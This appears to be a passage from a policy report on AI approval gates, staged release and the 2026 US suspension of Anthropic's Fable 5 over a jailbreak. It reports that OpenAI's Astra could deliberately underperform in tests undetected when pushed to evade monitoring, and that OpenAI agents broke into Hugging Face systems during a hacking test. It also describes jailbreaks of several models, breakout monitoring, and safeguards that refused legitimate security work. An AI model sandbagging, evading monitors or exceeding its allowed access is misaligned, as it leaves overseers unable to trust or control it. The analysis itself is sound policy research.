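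Installing patches faster carries its own risk. In May, Anthropic advised organisations to spend less time testing and installing patches. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) reports that organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, which can itself break systems. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this hurried patching. Officials and companies found no evidence that the outages as a group had a common cause, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

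A hospital or a bank therefore has to weigh the risk of an attack if it delays a patch against the risk of a breakdown if it installs the patch untested. A longer head start lets staff test each patch before installing it, so they don't have to accept as much of either risk.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between when an AI ability first appears and when it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that society should expect dangerous abilities to spread and use this time to prepare. The first model with a new ability is expensive, so only a few companies have one. The cost of matching it then falls quickly, and preventing others from matching it would require increasingly intrusive control over chips, software and research.

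*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how people can prepare. They can make a harmful use less likely, defend against it when it happens, or repair the damage afterwards. With hacking, for example, the police can pursue people who sell attack tools, software companies can fix flaws, and hospitals can keep backups to recover quickly. Several of these measures work against attackers of any strength, so they suit a defender who can't estimate that strength well.

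The buffer may be too short to finish preparing. For hacking in 2026, it lasted nearly five months, while open-source maintainers were repairing only about 100 of the reported flaws a month. At that pace, another five months of head start would have produced about 500 more patches. Doubling the number of people repairing flaws could have produced about as many extra patches without delaying any model, if the new people could work as fast as the existing ones. It therefore seems worth funding repair as well as delaying release. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, far less than the $100 million it offered in credits, which mostly pay for running the model.

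Staged release also gives only some defenders a buffer. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations by June. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that public models refused legitimate security work for many defenders outside these programmes. When the government restricted Fable 5, about 100 security researchers argued in an open letter that this took the best models from defenders without removing any real risk, according to The Next Web.

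After GLM-5.3 came out, a small security firm could be worse off than a criminal. In OpenAI's test, even Daybreak Blue users had only 2.0% of their advanced requests completed, while anyone could download GLM-5.3 and usually get past its refusals through prompting. The firm could download it too, and Fasano and colleagues accept that it can help defenders. But many companies and public bodies would hesitate to run a Chinese model on their own code, and most small firms lack the hardware for it. Criminals can buy access from someone who has the hardware.

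The laboratories reply that an attacker could pose as a defender to use a model that will do anything defenders ask. OpenAI accepts that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk but thinks enough defenders need them to justify it. It therefore also takes applications from individuals and considers, among other things, how much an applicant could strengthen security for others. Anthropic offers security professionals a similar verification scheme and points out that its public models can already find many flaws.

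This argument is partly right, because a small organisation rarely needs to find flaws itself. A clinic that uses Windows and Firefox gains more from Microsoft's and Mozilla's early access than it would from its own, if it installs the updates. The argument is weaker for volunteers who maintain small open-source projects, since nobody else will repair their code. It is weakest for security firms that attack their clients' systems to find flaws before criminals do. These firms need a model that will build the attack, and until OpenAI or Anthropic approves them, the most capable one available to them is probably an open-weight model that criminals also have.

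## Approval gates and their two kinds of error

Anthropic both set the condition for releasing Fable 5 and judged whether that condition had been met, so outsiders could hardly tell whether the safeguards had improved or the standard had dropped. An approval gate has a condition stated in advance, and often someone other than the developer decides whether the model meets it.

### The parts of a gate

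The trigger determines which models the gate covers. The evidence is what someone must produce about those models, such as test results, and the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Most gates also have a time limit for the decision and a way to appeal it.

American drug law shows how much the time limit can matter. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She found the safety evidence weak but could not show that the drug was dangerous, so she repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide,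 very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it.

An overworked gatekeeper who doesn't respond in time lets dangerous products through if the default is approval, and holds back harmless ones if the default is refusal. A short time limit, such as the thirty days of early access under Executive Order 14409, therefore works only if the government has enough reviewers.

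Appeals also have to be quick. Under the EU's AI Act, if the European Commission designates a model as a systemic risk, its developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. With catch-up times of four to seven months, the model may have lost its lead by then.

### Computing power or measured ability

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that number, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. Developers don't need approval before release, but the Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

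The advantage of computing power as a trigger is that a developer knows the amount before training starts, when the model can't yet do any harm. Outsiders can also check it roughly against the developer's chips and electricity use. But computing power doesn't measure what a model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. V3 nevertheless did about as well as leading closed models on many benchmarks.

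Such misses become more common as training methods improve. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model is trained with 10²⁵ operations, a developer can match it with an eighth of the computing power. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model on other grounds, but only after it notices the model.

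Companies' own gates are mostly based on a model's measured abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. These triggers are closer to what people fear, but nobody can apply them until the model exists, and the measurements may be too imprecise to show whether it has reached either level.

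For example, one of the triggers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. METR's index may not match Anthropic's definition exactly, but even if it did, its October interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate is too wide to show whether the company has reached double. OpenAI's equivalent trigger is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Because this could be confirmed only after months of acceleration, OpenAI also counts a superhuman AI researcher as an earlier sign.

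A gate can use both kinds of trigger. In Amodei's proposal, computing power determines which models a qualified outside party must test, and the test results determine whether the government may block them. If the computing-power trigger flags a harmless model, the developer loses only the time and money spent on the test. A small but dangerous model would still go untested.

### Where to draw the line

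After the tests, the gatekeeper has some estimate p of the chance that the model is dangerous. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of releasing is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold for blocking a model is a 50% chance that it is dangerous, so the gatekeeper should release it unless it is probably dangerous. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. The model that had a 7.7% chance of being dangerous after a clean test therefore stays blocked. It probably isn't dangerous, but nobody has shown that it is safe enough to release. The worse a miss is relative to a false alarm, the more of the burden of proof falls on the developer.

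With that line, a single test of this quality is useless, because even a model that passes can't be released. Adding a second test makes release possible. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, and counts each false alarm as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 20. It assumes the two tests fail for unrelated reasons.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
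|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Release after one clean test | 80 | 60 | 1,280 |
| Block every model | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Release after two clean tests | 152 | 18 | 512 |

The two-test gate is the best of these only if the tests are as good as the gatekeeper believes. If each test catches 40% of dangerous models instead of 70%, the gate misses 72 of them and the total cost is 1,592, about twice the cost of blocking everything. A gatekeeper who underestimates models in this way would do better to block them all.

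The line also depends on whether anyone can reverse the release. In the earlier example, withdrawing a closed model cut the harm to a fifth. If that makes a miss only 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the line rises to 20%. The gatekeeper should then release the 7.7% model if it is closed and block it if its weights would be public.

The costs are hard to estimate. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a false alarm cost $1 billion and a dangerous model were certain to do $200 billion of damage, the line would be 0.5%. If the dangerous model had only a 5% chance of doing that damage, the line would be 9%.

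### How companies' own gates handle doubt

Anthropic applied a rule of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it release a model with ordinary protections only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from certain dangerous abilities. Otherwise the model needed stricter protections, known as ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. But it couldn't rule this out, as it had done for earlier models, so it activated the stricter protections. These included filters for questions about such weapons and better security for the model's weights. They affected few ordinary users, so applying them unnecessarily would do little harm.

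OpenAI similarly began planning as though every new model could reach "High" cybersecurity risk. It did so after its models' score on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

The framework was stricter at the Critical level, where it required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It had already imposed a two-week pause on some training after its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face in July while taking a hacking test.

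The halt was partial. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training met the new rules by August 18 and continued, while its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also monitored Astra's reasoning and actions for attempts to break out. Here too, uncertainty was a reason to stop: staff were expected to halt the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

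OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The definition of Critical requires "many" such systems, so the rating still involved some judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

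OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later, 27 days after first raising the alarm. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It had therefore reduced false alarms about the whole model partly by accepting more false alarms about individual requests.

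OpenAI wrote the standard, judged the evidence and made the decision itself. Under the framework, a group of employees advises, the company's leadership decides and a board committee oversees the result. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework gives no number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that this requirement isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would block a model at a 5% risk or a 0.5% risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that lawmakers increasingly build such frameworks into reporting rules, so the omission matters beyond OpenAI.

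OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't cast doubt on a rating that was already the highest, but it makes a clean result for a similar model less convincing. The framework sensibly treats test results as a lower bound on ability, but it doesn't show how much to add to them.

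OpenAI has since added internal approval gates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes behavioural tests that could block staff from using the model. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its standards.

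GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't build adequate protections in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its models are safe, but doesn't promise to meet that standard if others don't.

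Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Such evidence is scarce, because rivals keep their best models private. Anthropic used to have to be more careful when it was unsure how dangerous a model was, but now it doesn't have to wait if it is unsure what its rivals have. By contrast, OpenAI's framework lets the company weaken safeguards in response to a rival's unsafe release only after rigorous confirmation and a public announcement, and the safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's.

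In August, OpenAI slowed Astra, while Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic can still pause in other cases, and it delayed training in November.

### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists set up a gate in the 1970s for a danger that nobody had measured. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, often into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and some feared this might create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins or DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

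The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with graded containment, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) developed into detailed rules in June 1976. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, from an ordinary bench to a sealed facility. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, and the NIH prohibited a few kinds of experiment. A committee could easily tell which rules applied, because the source of the DNA and the host organism were in the research plan.

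Scientists then tested their fears and found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. An NIH team led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. They were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules at the start of 1979 and several more times by 1982, when most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

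The first estimate of the danger was too high, and the gating process corrected it within a few years. Critics thought this was too slow. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the restrictions a mistake. But the full halt was short, and graded containment let most research continue while evidence accumulated.

The NIH had advantages that an AI regulator lacks. It paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money, and few laboratories had the necessary skills. Private companies did not have to follow its rules, although many did. Researchers could also test the feared organism in mice. The evidence mostly suggested less danger than expected, whereas the evidence on AI hacking in 2026 suggested more, so an AI gate has to be as easy to tighten as to relax.

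### Error rates in drug approval

Drug regulators have to balance the same two errors. The FDA usually requires trials in which an ineffective drug would pass at most 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked whether that limit suits every disease. They measured the harm of approving an ineffective drug by its side effects, and the harm of rejecting an effective one by the death and disability it would have prevented. They then calculated which limit would minimize expected harm.

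For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best limit was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%. The usual limit was therefore much too strict for one disease and somewhat too lax for the other. (These figures describe the trial, like the 30% of dangerous models that the example's test fails to catch. They aren't comparable with the 4.8% line, which concerns the chance that a particular model is dangerous.)

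An AI gate with one standard for every danger would make similar mistakes. Amodei expects biological attacks to be harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the harm could be much greater. That would justify a lower threshold for blocking deployment over biological risks. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat could use statistics on deaths and disability to estimate the harm from each kind of error, but no such record exists for AI disasters. A ratio like 20 to 1 is therefore a judgement that the gatekeeper should publish and defend.

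### Should governments approve releases?

Amodei compares leading AI models to aircraft, which are useful but can kill many people if badly built. In June 2026 he argued that disclosure rules were no longer enough because Mythos Preview had shown that the danger was real. He would limit the government's power to four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A public agency could test the models, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations to do it.

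Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is a good argument for giving governments the power to stop AI developers, because a government can stop all the developers in its territory at once. It can also consider harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

One objection to approval is that it protects established companies, and there is evidence of this in medicine. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had greatly reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies, while large ones gained sales from the weaker competition. In AI, a computing threshold exempts the smallest developers, and outside testing should cost little compared with developing a leading model. Delay is a bigger burden, because a two-month review takes up 29% to 50% of a lead of four to seven months. Slow approval could therefore hurt the leading company most.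 The advantage would go to companies that know the reviewers well enough to get through faster, and Anthropic would probably be one of them.

An official could also block a company for political reasons. Amodei wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a right to an independent appeal would help. But the evidence may include working attacks that nobody should publish, which would make it harder for the public to check whether a refusal was fair.

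Amodei also warns that when a company fixes a detailed list of safety requirements in advance, the least useful ones can end up taking 95% of the effort. Laws are harder to correct than company policies. He thinks drug approval, which typically takes seven to eight years, is already too slow for the medicines he expects from AI. If approving an AI model took that long, newer models would overtake it before the review finished.

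Announcing a gate can also cause a rush to release. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that North Carolina landowners cut their trees earlier if endangered red-cockaded woodpeckers lived nearby, since the birds' arrival would have restricted logging. An AI developer that expects a refusal has a similar reason to release its model before the gate takes effect. Since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, a law should cover large open-weight releases from the day the government announces it, even if its other provisions take effect later.

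The most serious objection is that users and attackers will move to developers outside the gate. Suppose 60% of the harm from a dangerous model would happen anyway, because attackers could switch to an equally capable foreign one. Blocking the model then prevents only 40% of the harm, so the ratio of the harm prevented by a correct block to the harm done by a false alarm falls from 20 to 8. The probability of danger above which the gatekeeper should block rises from 4.8% to 11%, so the gatekeeper should release the model with a 7.7% probability. If honest users would also switch, a false alarm does less harm, which lowers the threshold again.

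This objection matters less when the gated developers have a long lead, because attackers can't switch until someone outside the gate has an equal model. A gatekeeper who underestimates foreign developers will keep blocking a model after the block has stopped protecting anyone. Each refusal should therefore have an expiry date, and the gatekeeper should decide again as soon as testers find an equally capable model that anyone can download.

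## The American review system and the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the United States had no law designed to block dangerous AI models. President Trump set up a voluntary review on June 2. Ten days later his Commerce Department used export controls, a power meant for goods and technology going abroad, to take Anthropic's newest model off the market.

### Executive Order 14409

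Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, decides how strong a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The trigger is a measured ability, as in the companies' own frameworks, but it covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

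A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order is therefore written for staged releases, in which the public gets the model last. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate, and to form a clearinghouse that checks reported software flaws and coordinates repairs.

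An earlier draft included a request for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). If competitors take four to seven months to catch up, a 90-day review would take up 43% to 75% of a leading developer's head start, compared with 14% to 25% for a 30-day review.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". Under the final text, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing such a model. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress, so he gave up little by refusing it.

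The order gives only a supporting role to the part of the Commerce Department that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI cannot restrict the models it tests. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April its new director lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments days after Trump signed the order. CAISI's joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 still came out in July.

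### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, almost two months before the review framework was due. Both use the same underlying model. The public received Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer.

Researchers at Amazon, one of those partners, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials first tried persuasion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one official told Axios the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

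At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

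On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

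### Who knew what

Amazon's researchers had shown that their method could get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The code was less than a full attack, but the safeguards should have blocked it.

The government knew about this report and knew that Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. A complete failure of the safeguards would therefore have given the public a tool meant for vetted defenders. The government may not have known how much further someone could take the method. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used export controls only when that failed.

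Anthropic knew much more about the safeguards. It had spent thousands of hours testing them with the US government, AISI and private firms, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But it knew little about what worried the government, because the letter gave no details and officials had described their evidence only verbally. By that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It concluded that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

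Anthropic then spent two weeks examining the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The filter stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Because so few requests are malicious, even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that catches 99% of those but also stops 1% of the harmless ones blocks about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one.

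Anthropic is the only source for much of this account, including the tests of weaker models, the 99% figure and the vagueness of the government's letter. It is also the only public source for the report that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Other sources confirm the outline. Lutnick himself announced the end of the controls, and Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* gives the same dates for them. According to the Atlantic Council, the security researchers also argued in their open letter that nothing made the model uniquely dangerous.

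### Was the halt justified?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the government raised a false alarm, because Amazon's method gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But officials did not have most of those results on June 12, so it is fairer to judge the halt by what they could have known then.

Amazon's finding was fairly weak evidence of danger, because skilled testers can find a narrow jailbreak in almost any model. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT that spring, in less than 12 hours each. Suppose officials initially saw a 5% chance that Fable 5's safeguards had a serious weakness. If researchers would find a narrow jailbreak 90% of the time when there is such a weakness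 and 60% when there isn't, Amazon's finding raises the chance only to 7.3%.

That could still justify a short halt. Since a developer can turn a closed model off and on, the government can reconsider every day. Another day of suspension is worthwhile if the chance of a serious weakness, times the harm attackers would do that day, exceeds the model's benefits that day. At 7.3%, the harm would have to be about 14 times the benefits, which is plausible for a model that can break into well-defended systems. If comparisons with weaker models then cut the chance to 1%, the harm would have to be 100 times the benefits.

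Those comparisons are quick because testers only have to try the same task on other models. Anthropic had already done this for GPT-5.5 by the evening of June 12, and CAISI could probably have checked the result within days. On the public evidence, it would have been reasonable to stop Fable 5 for a weekend because of this jailbreak, but not for 19 days.

Hardening is a better reason for the longer halt, because it doesn't depend on how bad one jailbreak was. Trump's June 2 order had told agencies to prioritise the defence of their systems within 30 days, so a halt until the end of June fits that schedule. But when Lutnick announced the return of Fable 5, he wrote about the government's work with Anthropic to bring the model into "alignment" with American interests. It isn't clear how much hardening the agencies did in 19 days, though the slow repairs under Project Glasswing suggest it may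 not have been much.

Cutting off Mythos 5 is hard to defend on either ground. Its users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so they had no need to get past Fable 5's. For two weeks, the order cut off people who had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws.

The government may also have had motives other than safety. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Transformer, this history made it hard to tell whether the government feared the model or wanted to punish its developer. Even if the halt was justified, outsiders would therefore have learned little from it about how dangerous Fable 5 was.

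The Atlantic Council proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a widely used model, and to send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. Written reasons would have helped Anthropic answer the charge in June. But a government that has to show ongoing harm can't act until attackers have succeeded, which is too late for the worst cases. A 30-day limit also would not have shortened the 19-day halt. A limit of three or four days, with new test results required for each renewal, would suit a closed model better.

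The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing what they find if disclosure can lead to enforcement. Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a partner's main product within days, so the next company to find a jailbreak may hesitate to tell anyone outside the developer.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes rating each jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity and each level is several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores for four things:

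- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but can't lower it. This favours false alarms over misses, which is sensible if misses do more harm.

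Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but it would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak therefore becomes less severe as weaker models catch up, and a government that underestimates those models will overestimate the jailbreak's severity.

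Amazon's finding would also be rated CJS-0, going by Anthropic's account of its tests. With the scale, both sides would have focused on the right question, whether other models could do the same. But the scale only helps once someone has the answers, and on June 12 officials may not have known how broad the method was. The draft doesn't explain how to score something unknown. Officials could have worked out the highest and lowest plausible levels and ordered a halt only until tests had narrowed the range.

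The scale also doesn't determine who does the scoring or at which level on it a government should act. The companies that drafted it sell AI models or access to them, so they would benefit from low scores. Government testers would need to be able to repeat the scoring.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On June 26, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

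The delay did less damage than the Fable 5 order, because a late launch doesn't take away a tool people already depend on. But the public still couldn't judge whether the delay was worthwhile. De Mooy notes that nobody has published when the review began, what would have justified extending it, or how officials chose the roughly 100 organisations with access.

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework required by the June order was finished, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials privately told companies that the review would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to people cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* suggests that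 the aim was to keep American developers competitive with China.

The exemption makes little difference for Moonshot, which would have had no reason to volunteer its models. CAISI can test a Chinese model once it is available, as it did with Kimi K3. The exemption matters more for American companies that publish weights, such as Meta and Nvidia, because they have reasons to cooperate with the government and a review before publication is the last chance to restrict their models.

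In September, a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies received. On October 13, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered.

### Licensing and secrecy

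Critics call the result a licensing system in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this charge on June 26, and the more left-wing Center for American Progress repeated it during Congress's August recess. They argue that a government request isn't really voluntary when the last company to refuse one lost its main product. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to a president having this power without published rules or approval from Congress, since he could use it to favour a friendly company.

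The critics are right about how the system worked that summer, even though the order creates no penalty for staying out and OpenAI waited only 12 days for its approval. The company had planned an open launch and changed its plan at the government's request, two weeks after the Fable 5 order. An ordinary licence would at least come with criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the flexible approach by arguing that any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy. He thought that nobody could yet certify a model as safe, and that the review's main use was to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities. The government might use those for defence or its own attacks, so it would want to keep what it learned private.

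That is a good reason to hide the test questions and results, but a weaker one to hide which abilities trigger a review, how long it can last and what happens when time runs out. De Mooy points out that the government has long published the strength of encryption its export rules cover while keeping its assessment methods classified. She would also let a model's release go ahead when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Without basic figures on reviews and outcomes, nobody outside the government can tell how often it holds back a harmless model or passes a dangerous one.

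### Changes by December

At the end of September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord covers how companies monitor their own models, including unreleased ones. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration hadn't said how it would check compliance. At a December 3 meeting with officials, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

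By then CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics influence its findings, while others hoped it would bring more money and attention.

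A bill in Congress would make the review compulsory. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 by a Democrat and a Republican, would require developers to give the NSA access before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would check whether a model could help with hacking or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

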